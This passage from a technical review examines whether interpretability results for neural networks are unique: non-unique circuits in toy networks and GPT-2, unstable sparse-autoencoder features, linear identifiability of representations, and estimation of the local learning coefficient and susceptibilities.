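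Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. For the first strategy, they deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer and listed every way to divide a neuron's activations into 0 and 1 that matched some logic gate. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the second strategy, they tried only two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that passed every swap. Both algorithms passed, with a combined total of 159 different mappings.

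These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. And if a second layer merely copies the first, we can locate OR in either layer, because overwriting either copy has the same effect on the output. Most people would say that the first layer computes OR and the second passes the result on. A more troubling result is that two different algorithms both passed a test meant to show which one the network uses.

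Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, since the search skipped circuits that used more than about 70% of the network.

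Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Language models are much wider than these networks and learn many more tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate the two trends to them.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but in its last few layers, which are three neurons wide, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour. Each can be combined with any working circuit from the earlier layers to form one for the whole network, so if the earlier layers have a working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

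Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks on toy tasks. Two binary inputs give only four cases, so many wrong explanations can fit them all. But the researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Circuits in GPT-2

Several papers from 2026 look for the same problem in pretrained language models. A common test is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that could perform this task with every other connection set to zero. They penalised each new search for reusing connections that an earlier search had found.

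Chen and colleagues obtained two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. The two shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of those that appeared in either. This is about double the overlap expected by chance, since two random selections of these sizes from GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections would share about 46, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. After 20 searches, the circuits had only 11 connections in common.

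The two circuits are probably less independent than their small overlap suggests. With the first circuit's connections removed, the rest of GPT-2 scores only 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, although it still contains 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Since the second circuit works alone, either the 96 shared connections are very important to it or the surrounding connections interfere with it.

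Chen and colleagues found a small core of three connections, which run from the input through one feed-forward layer and one attention head to the output and reach 86.7% by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model hardly affects its accuracy, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task, though they did find good circuits after splitting the sentences into two groups by which of the two names comes first. They conclude that no component is indispensable, which is true of single connections but not of the core as a whole, at least for the whole task.

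They also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If each connection adds roughly a fixed amount to the final score, different sets of connections can have the same total, just as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of connections, so some will inevitably have nearly the same total, and a small difference in the total doesn't change which name scores highest. But the argument also suggests that a search through that many subsets may assemble a circuit that works in isolation without finding anything that the full model relies on as a unit.

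### Small groups of neurons

Researchers often support a claim about a mechanism by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, starts from an example by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". This shows that the group affects the answer, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary or that no other group would have the same effect.

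To investigate this, Yavuz asked three smaller models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from asking only the first step, where the answer is "Simba". This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

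A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so.

Alternatives were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead. Two separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where it led by less than 4 points, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, but the same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1 point. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons will overturn it, so there are 495 smallest subsets, and many pairs of them share no neurons. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must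 overlap.

The effects Yavuz measured were close to additive. In the imaginary case, the question "which neurons change the answer?" has 495 answers, but "how much does each neuron contribute?" has only one. Part of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from asking for a smallest sufficient set, and a table of each neuron's contribution would avoid it. The table would still depend on the intervention and on which 12 neurons Yavuz selected.

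### Would two analysts report the same thing?

A circuit also depends on many choices by the person looking for it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices matter. Mahale had in mind the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation of how high-risk systems work. The study varied seven choices, including the search method, what replaces a deleted connection and how to score the result, and took every option from published software. There were 15,840 combinations for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely it is spread.

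Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour depends on early layers and is widely distributed. The next most common, from 28%, was that it depends on a few components in late layers. Mahale proposes accepting a statement as evidence only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agree on it, or more under a stricter standard, but no statement came close to 80%.

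Circuit size partly explains the contradiction between early and late layers. Mahale's counts imply that nearly nine in ten of the "early and distributed" statements came from circuits with at least 5,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, the disagreement rate falls to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits. Much disagreement remains, and the average understates it for smaller circuits because the largest circuits all yield the same statement. For sizes from 10 to 2,000 connections, the rate is between 34% and 58%.

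The circuits in Mahale's data differed in behavior as well as structure. Two circuits agreed on which sentences they got right only slightly more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. At the largest sizes, for example, the circuits were about 95% accurate, so independent errors would make them agree on about 90% of sentences, and they agreed on 92%. This is evidence against one possible reply, that the circuits look different but do the same thing. Mahale attributes that view to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which varied the inputs within a task and found structurally distinct circuits that implement the same computation.

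Many of the smallest circuits should perhaps not have counted as explanations, because they were right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. A study restricted to circuits that perform well might find more agreement. It would also need to cover more than one model and one task.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for better units for explaining a network. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express the original network's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and one might respond to legal language and another to the name of a city. The list usually contains many more features than the activations have dimensions, so in principle many different lists could represent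 the activations equally well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature within about 45 degrees of it (a cosine of at least 0.7).

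By this fairly generous standard, about 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. More training reduced this unstable share, but it levelled off near 8%. Deleting the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments, while the stable ones responded more often to phrases and broader meanings.

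Even the unstable features, taken together, occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided it in different ways. If the activations fill a plane evenly, for example, north and east describe it as well as north-east and north-west do. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred almost every time, but features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

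Other settings give less stable results. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, and reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 between the best-matched features of different runs. Features also depend on the autoencoder's size. Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and that many of the larger one's features broke down into combinations of other features. A feature that recurs in 96 runs at one size may therefore not be a basic unit of the model.

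The design of the autoencoder also involves a trade-off between how stable its features are and how much of the variation in the activations it captures. In an older type, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but it captured 83% of the variation, compared with 89% for the type in the main experiment. To avoid this trade-off, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new autoencoder from those that recurred most often. It was more stable and captured nearly as much of the variation.

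The most useful control was an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic methods still produced descriptions that scored well for many of its features, but hardly any of those features recurred between training runs of the autoencoder. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real, and retraining the autoencoder to see whether the feature recurs is an easy check.

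### Stricter tests

One response to a standard that admits too many explanations is to tighten it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation will be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. They look instead to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. In its full form, the theory requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and allows it to leave out a component only if that component has no causal effect.

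Some results suggest that stricter standards make explanations more consistent. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of one search method. The least similar pair of runs shared 6% of their connections when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34% when it had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to connections that preserve GPT-2's general behaviour and have little to do with the task. Even if they are right, an account of the model's actual output arguably has to cover those connections too.

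A better control can also rule out a wrong interpretation. In a separate experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal reduced the model's lead for the right answer by 27% on questions about capital cities, while removing random neurons had no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference, which is evidence against the interpretation that they carry the name of the capital. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they were more likely supplying a constant that later layers needed.

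### Treating equivalent explanations as one

We could also accept that several explanations will pass the available tests, and ask which of them really differ. Networks that differ only in the order of their neurons don't need separate explanations, and something similar may be true of many circuits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers state which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart, and claim only what all of these have in common. This applies the idea of an identified quantity to explanations. Whether two explanations count as equivalent depends on the available tests. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

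In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of two models by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, then check whether each model's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If both models work in the same way, the two outcomes should be about equally likely, and the equivalence score is close to 1. If a model's activations are always more similar to those of its own variant, the score is 0.

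They tested the method on 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six underlying algorithms sort the list, and two count its entries. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the John-and-Mary task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This is consistent with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

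This method lets us compare two models without first explaining either, but it still depends on a circuit. For the pretrained models, Sun and Toneva altered components outside the circuits that earlier researchers had published, and the results from GPT-2 suggest that a different search could have included different components in those circuits.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest looking for what stays the same across training runs and models. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same as a model grows, even when different components carry it out, and they interpret the shared regions of unstable features in the same way. If the details change but a more abstract description still holds, the abstract description is probably the better explanation.

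### Prediction and control

For some purposes, uniqueness may not matter. An engineer who wants to stop a model from giving a certain answer needs only one intervention that works, even if several would. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which the two sides wanted different things from an explanation. Makelov and colleagues had warned that an intervention can change a model's behaviour through a pathway that is normally dormant, and so give a false picture of how the model usually works. Wu and colleagues replied that their explanations still allowed people to predict and control the model.

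An intervention that works in testing may fail elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues give the example of making a model refuse harmful requests by changing its activations. Success shows that the change causes refusal on the prompts tested, but not that it acts on *the* refusal mechanism or that it will work against new prompts designed to get round refusals. If two explanations fit all the tests so far but imply different results on new prompts, someone who relies on the model needs to know which is right.

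Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should at least disclose their assumptions. Economists normally state the assumptions that would justify a causal claim, and Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to do the same. They think a paper should state whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were wrong. They write that "validation is not identification". If deleting a circuit ruins a behaviour, for instance, the claim that this circuit is the mechanism also assumes that no other pathway contributes.

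An audit of ten prominent papers found that none had a section on identification assumptions and that five treated a successful test as conclusive. A second audit of 30 papers reached similar conclusions, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show whether the main text has such a section. The proposal to disclose these assumptions doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Disclosure won't make an explanation unique, but it would let readers see which alternatives the researchers had ruled out.

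### Is there one real explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network which generalises well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can discover. They call this the "ur-explanation", an idealised account of how the network computes its outputs from its learned representations, and argue that it is unique.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories correctly predict many things nobody has yet observed, which would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. Similarly, a network that does well on new data has probably picked up some real structure in the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions have the effects it implies, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation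 were badly wrong.

When an explanation passes tests that it would be unlikely to pass by luck, that is a good reason to reject the view that explanations of networks are just stories. The stable features in GPT-2 count against that view, since they recur in run after run and almost vanish when the weights are random. The argument is weaker as evidence that an explanation is unique, because two algorithms for the XOR network passed every test that Méloux and colleagues set. A coincidence is also less surprising after a long search. If a researcher tries a million explanations and each has a one in 10,000 chance of passing by luck, about 100 will pass.

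For any given input, a network performs one particular series of multiplications and additions, so a complete record of them is unique. But such a record, like a list of all the weights, rarely explains much. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and what it should leave out depends, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say, on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do. Someone who wants a rough way to steer a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

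Two explanations can therefore both be right if they summarise the same calculation at different levels of detail. They conflict when they imply different results for the same intervention, as the two readings of the small XOR network did when we overwrote its second neuron with 0.5. In that case, we could run the experiment to find out which one was wrong.

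## Quantities that can be read from a trained network

We can calculate quantities such as the angle between two internal representations by a fixed rule, without explaining how the network works. The result may still depend on arbitrary features of the weights, such as the scale of a neuron. To interpret it, we need to know which parameter changes leave it the same and what it measures about the network.

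### Representations that are fixed up to a linear map

A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for it. A network's outputs can almost determine the representation in its last hidden layer, even when many different sets of weights would give the same outputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* for a family of models that includes many classifiers and language models such as GPT-2.

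Each of these models represents an input x as a vector f(x) and each possible answer y as a vector g(y), both with M entries. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a possible next token (a word or part of one). The score of y is the inner product of f(x) and g(y), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The proof uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities. For answers y₁ and y₂, the log-odds are f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)). If M pairs of answers have linearly independent difference vectors, their M log-odds determine every entry of the representation f(x). A second network with the same probabilities has the same log-odds. If its difference vectors for those pairs are also linearly independent, its representation of every input is the first network's multiplied by the same invertible matrix.

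Suppose that M = 2 and the possible answers are "cat", "dog" and "car". In network A, the log-odds of cat against car are f₁, and those of dog against car are f₂. In network B, they are f₁ + f₂ and f₂. An image with log-odds of 3 and 1 then has the representation (3, 1) in A and (2, 1) in B. An image with log-odds of 1 and −3 has the representation (1, −3) in A and (4, −3) in B. The two representations are at right angles in A but only about 63 degrees apart in B. The angle between representations is therefore not identified, and neither are distances or single entries. But if a weighted sum of A's entries predicts some property of the image, a different weighted sum of B's entries predicts it exactly as well. Researchers can therefore use such sums, known as linear probes, to test what information the last layer contains.

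The theorem requires at least M + 1 possible answers, where M is the number of entries in the representation. Language models easily meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand entries in its representation. A classifier with 10 classes and a representation of 512 numbers does not meet it. Its log-odds depend on at most 9 directions, and values along the other 503 can change without affecting them.

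To test whether the result holds approximately in practice, Roeder and colleagues compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. For each pair of models, they looked for the linear maps that maximized the correlation between the two representations. The last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover. In a separate image experiment, the similarity rose with the amount of data and the number of hidden units. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the four GPT-2 models, which differ in width and make different predictions, so that comparison is only suggestive.

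### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, and even models with nearly equal probabilities can have representations that are far from being linear maps of each other. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct such a pair of models with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below any given tolerance.

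The divergence gives little weight to unlikely answers, while the log-odds that determine the representation weight all answers equally. Suppose one model gives a photo a 99.99% chance of being a cat, 0.009% of being a dog and 0.001% of being a truck, and another model swaps the last two figures. The divergence is only about 0.0002, but the log-odds of dog against truck are 2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second. The construction relies on the same effect. As the answer vectors grow from length 3 to length 18, both models become more confident and the divergence falls from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between their representations, after the best linear maps, never exceeds about 0.001.

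Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with only two numbers in the last hidden layer. In one run, the trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The two networks performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their predictions were not nearly the same, however, since the divergence between the networks was about 1.1.

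A stricter distance between models, based on how their log-probabilities vary across inputs and answers, limits how much their representations can differ. If the distance is ε and the representations have M dimensions, the dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means that the representations are uncorrelated. For M = 768, as in the smallest GPT-2, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065. Even the classifiers with two-dimensional representations were too far apart for it to help. On artificial data, wider networks were closer together and had more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues call the identifiability of earlier layers an open problem.

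### The geometry of a hidden layer

Many researchers compare representations by taking the inner product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs and collecting the results in a table, called a representational similarity matrix. This method does not account for linear maps between representations. Neuroscientists correlate these matrices with ones made from brain recordings to judge whether a network and a brain work in similar ways.

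The table can change greatly while the function stays the same. The temperature network from the section on Watanabe's argument has four neurons, with activations (2, 0, 0, 0) when the room is 2 degrees too hot and (0, 2, 0, 0) when it is 2 degrees too cold. Their inner product is zero, so the network's representations of the two cases seem unrelated. Adding a fifth neuron, relu(x + 10), with an outgoing weight of zero does not change the function. But the new neuron's activations are 12 and 8, so the inner product rises to 96 and the cosine between the two representations rises from 0 to 0.96.

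*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the known symmetries of networks with one hidden layer can change the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features (the activations of single neurons), or by undoing these changes. Each neuron contributes separately to the table, and in a ReLU network, rescaling can give these contributions any positive weights.

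The range of possible tables grows with the network's width. Suppose we have any reference table for 20 typical inputs with at least 19 entries each. A ReLU network with 189 more neurons than a function needs can compute that function and have a table whose correlation with the reference is as close to 1 or −1 as we like. This holds whatever the function is, so a high correlation with brain recordings is weak evidence that a wide network computes what the brain computes.

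Some properties stay the same. Every version of a ReLU network that these symmetries can produce has at least one neuron that switches on or off at each crease in the function. The temperature network, for example, must have neurons that switch at −5, 0 and 5 degrees. A tanh network contains every feature of the smallest equivalent network, up to a scale factor.

Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which the table is unique, provided we choose the version with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Spare neurons then contribute nothing, and the table weights each feature by its contribution to the function. Weight decay, a common penalty in training, pushes networks towards such versions, but training may not reach them. The theorems cover only one hidden layer, and the listed symmetries may not produce every equivalent network.

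These results are compatible with linear identifiability. Rescaling is a linear map, so the theorem of Roeder and colleagues allows it, and a neuron with no outgoing weight violates the theorem's condition on the answer vectors. A comparison that allows for any linear map is unaffected by rescaling, but neurons with no outgoing weight remain a problem.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

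The local learning coefficient λ measures how fast the region of nearly optimal weights around a trained network shrinks as we tighten the tolerance. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it as follows:

1. Calculate the average loss of the trained weights on n examples.
2. Starting from those weights, take many small steps. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of examples, with some random noise and a pull back towards the starting point.
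3. Wait until the loss has levelled off, then average it over the remaining steps.
4. Subtract the loss from step 1 and multiply by n/log n.

With a million examples, n/log n is about 72,400. If the average loss rises from 0.500 to 0.501, the estimate is therefore about 72.

The steps draw approximate samples from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

where w* is the trained parameter, β is 1/log n and γ sets the strength of the pull. As with WBIC, the average total loss exceeds the loss at the centre by about λ/β, so multiplying by β recovers λ. We can check this for a single weight without the pull. If K = w², the average of K is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½. If K = w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives ¼. Both answers are exactly right.

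Lau and colleagues tested the method on networks without activation functions, for which Aoyagi had derived exact coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. However, the exact value for each network is the smallest coefficient among all its best parameters, and they did not know for certain that the parameters they tested had that coefficient.

The estimate depends most on the step size. If the steps are too small, the sampler does not explore far enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the calculation fail. The estimate can even be negative if the sampler finds a lower loss than it started with. A strong pull toward the starting point can also hide the shape of the loss.

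### One function, two coefficients

Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates do not affect λ, because they stretch small volumes by a bounded factor, which changes the constant in front of ε^λ but not the exponent. Reordering neurons or rescaling a ReLU neuron therefore leaves λ the same. The estimator's pull depends on ordinary distance between weights, so the estimator need not be exactly invariant, though Lau and colleagues report an experiment that confirmed its invariance under rescaling.

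Parameters that compute the same function can have different values of λ. Suppose a network has one neuron that squares its input, y = a·(bx)² + noise, and the true function is zero. Up to a constant factor, K = a²b⁴, so every parameter with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal. Near (a, b) = (1, 0), K is about b⁴ and λ is ¼. Near (0, 1), K is about a² and λ is ½. If K can be at most 0.0001, b can move by 0.1 in either direction at the first point, but a can move by only 0.01 at the second. No smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss takes one point to the other.

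So λ is not identified, and nobody could infer it from the outputs alone. It depends on the particular weights that compute the function, and measures how much they can vary before the loss rises. A difference in λ can help tell two mechanisms apart, but it does not show what either mechanism is.

A low λ does not mean that the function is simple in any general sense. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1,

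w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is ½ when the truth is f₁ and only 1/16 when it is f₂, because small values of w hardly change w⁸. They accept Skalse's point that it would be circular to explain why networks prefer simple functions by saying that they prefer a low λ. They suspect that λ means more in real networks, whose weights act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but they leave this as a question for future research.

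Another objection is that redundant parameters are a problem only for theories that count parameters. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a classical measure of complexity, is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The classifier "positive if x > ab" has two parameters, but its VC dimension is 1, the same as for "positive if x > c", because both classes contain the same functions. Redundancy alone is therefore no reason to prefer λ.

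Lau and colleagues also give the better reason for using λ instead of the VC dimension, which is that λ describes one trained network on one kind of data, while the VC dimension describes everything the architecture could compute. Networks that classify real photographs well can also fit random labels, so a measure of what they could compute does not explain why they do well on real photographs. The disadvantage of λ is that, unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the unknown true distribution.

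### Gradient descent

The theorems about λ concern a Bayesian posterior, but gradient descent produces a single set of weights. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore use λ to determine which region of low loss has the most posterior probability, and use experiments to study when training moves there.

Cullen and colleagues study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only after much more training. Their networks have one hidden layer that squares its inputs, and are trained on addition modulo a prime number p. They interpret grokking as a move from a memorising region with a high λ to a generalising region with a lower λ, to which the posterior eventually gives more weight when the training losses are about equal. In their experiments, estimates of λ during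 training tracked the onset of generalisation.

They also derive formulas for λ. At a typical solution of a network with K hidden neurons, 2p inputs and p outputs, λ is K(3p − 1)/2 if K is not too large. For p = 97 and K = 100, this gives 14,500, while half the number of weights is 14,550. The difference of 50 comes entirely from the arbitrary scale of each neuron, so a much lower λ requires an atypical solution.

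Lau and colleagues found similar evidence in larger networks. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with various settings, and higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to a lower estimated λ and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. This may be partly because noisy gradient descent with a constant step size resembles sampling from a posterior under some conditions. But these results don't prove that gradient descent generally leads to a low λ, and Lau and colleagues say that the role of λ in determining which solutions are favoured has been rigorously established only for Bayesian learning.

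### Compressing language models

If a network's loss barely changes when its weights move, we should be able to store the weights less precisely. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether λ predicts how precisely the weights must be stored in Pythia, a family of language models with published versions from throughout training. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5.

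Models with a higher estimated λ needed more precision. For models with up to 6.9 billion weights, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training, with an R² of about 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), though the fits leave out some of the versions. Both λ and the required precision tended to rise during training, so that shared trend may explain part of the correlation. Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. For example, when Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the largest model's compressibility levelled off late in training while λ kept rising.

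In their theoretical argument, rounding confines the weights to a small cell around each allowed value, and the cell's volume should be no larger than that of the region of nearly optimal weights. For d weights and a tolerance ε, this gives about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. The formula does not predict the actual number of bits. The estimates of λ were in the hundreds, so at a tolerance of 0.5, it gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight for the largest model, while rounding each weight to one of just two values takes a whole bit. One reason is that a cell can have a small volume and still extend outside a long, thin region.

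The estimates themselves are probably far too low. Urdshals and colleagues found the theoretically justified temperature too unstable, so they multiplied the rise in loss by 30 instead of n/log n, and set the pull γ to 300. In a direction where the loss is ½hs² at distance s, an ideal sampler with these settings contributes

½ · h/(h + 10)

to the estimate. The correct contribution is ½ for any positive h. A direction with h = 10 therefore counts for only half of what it should, and one with h = 1 for about a tenth. The sampler also took only 100 or 200 steps per run, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 in the earlier tests on networks without activation functions. Even so, one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end processor.

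Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the settings affect the estimates and that the values for large networks are unrealistic. They therefore compare versions of the same model with the same settings, hoping that the errors do not distort the comparison. The link with compression is some evidence that this works. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes another way to measure the local volume, which needs only a few samples.

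λ is difficult to estimate partly because it describes what happens as the tolerance approaches zero, while any estimate uses a finite tolerance. If K = a² + 0.000001·b², then λ is 1, because the loss rises in both directions. But if b stays between −1 and 1, an estimate with a multiplier of 30 gives ½, because b hardly affects the loss. For an engineer who wants to know how many directions matter at a practical level of precision, ½ is arguably more useful. But the theorems about free energy and prediction error concern the exact λ and do not automatically apply to the estimate.

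Urdshals and colleagues treat each chunk of text as one observation because successive words are not independent. They note that their theory does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after the initial training.

A single number for the whole network cannot show which part of it has changed. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) aims to connect λ to particular mechanisms, so that measurements during training could show when and where a mechanism forms. One obstacle, according to the paper, is that no pretrained language model comes with an independently identified mechanism to check these measurements against.

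### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities describe how individual parts of a network, such as attention heads, respond to changes in the data. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced them by analogy with physics, where a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a small outside influence, such as a magnetic field.

Let φ be a quantity that measures the behaviour of one component, and let ⟨φ⟩ₕ be its average over the posterior after we shift the data by a small amount h towards some kind of text. *Patterning* (2026) defines the susceptibility as the derivative of ⟨φ⟩ₕ with respect to h at h = 0.

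For example, suppose we estimate the mean w of a normal distribution with a flat prior, and the data have an average of 2. If we replace a share h of the data with observations equal to 5, the posterior mean becomes 2 + 3h. The susceptibility of w is therefore 3, and replacing 1% of the data raises the posterior mean by 0.03.

We can measure this without retraining the network. The derivative equals −nβ times the covariance between φ and the change in loss that the shift would cause, computed over weights sampled with the original data. We can therefore get susceptibilities from the same kind of sampling that gives λ. If weights that do better on the added text tend to have a higher φ, the susceptibility is positive.

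*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) shifts the data towards one token in one context at a time, which gives a table with a row for each token in its context and a column for each component. A standard matrix decomposition then finds groups of rows and columns that vary together. *Structural Inference* used such a table for a transformer with 3 million weights to separate induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, from multigram heads, which deal with common short sequences of tokens.

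Reordering the heads in a layer only reorders the columns. But the sampler must stay near the trained weights. Otherwise, heads could swap places during sampling, as component labels can in a mixture model, and every head in a layer could end up with the same average behaviour and susceptibilities.

According to *Towards Spectroscopy*, susceptibilities are sensitive to how a model computes a prediction. Two networks with the same outputs can therefore have different susceptibility tables, so susceptibilities may help researchers compare mechanisms. But they have the same sampling problems as λ, and the studies before *Towards Spectroscopy* covered only very small language models. A large entry shows only that a head's behaviour and the loss on some text vary together among nearby weights. Researchers still have to inspect the head or intervene on it to find out what it computes.

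## When a learned parameter can be trusted

Whether non-identifiability does any harm depends on what somebody wants to do with the parameter. Suppose doctors track the amount of HIV in a patient's blood and fit a standard model of the infection:

T′ = s − dT − βTV
I′ = βTV − δI
V′ = pI − cV

In this model of a viral infection, the body makes healthy cells T at rate s, and they die at rate d or become infected at rate βV. Infected cells I die at rate δ and release virus V at rate p, and the body clears the virus at rate c. Doctors measure only V. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) shows that these measurements leave the parameters ambiguous in two ways. V stays the same if T, I and s are all ten times larger and p is ten times smaller. It also stays the same if c and δ swap values and the initial number of infected cells changes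 to match.

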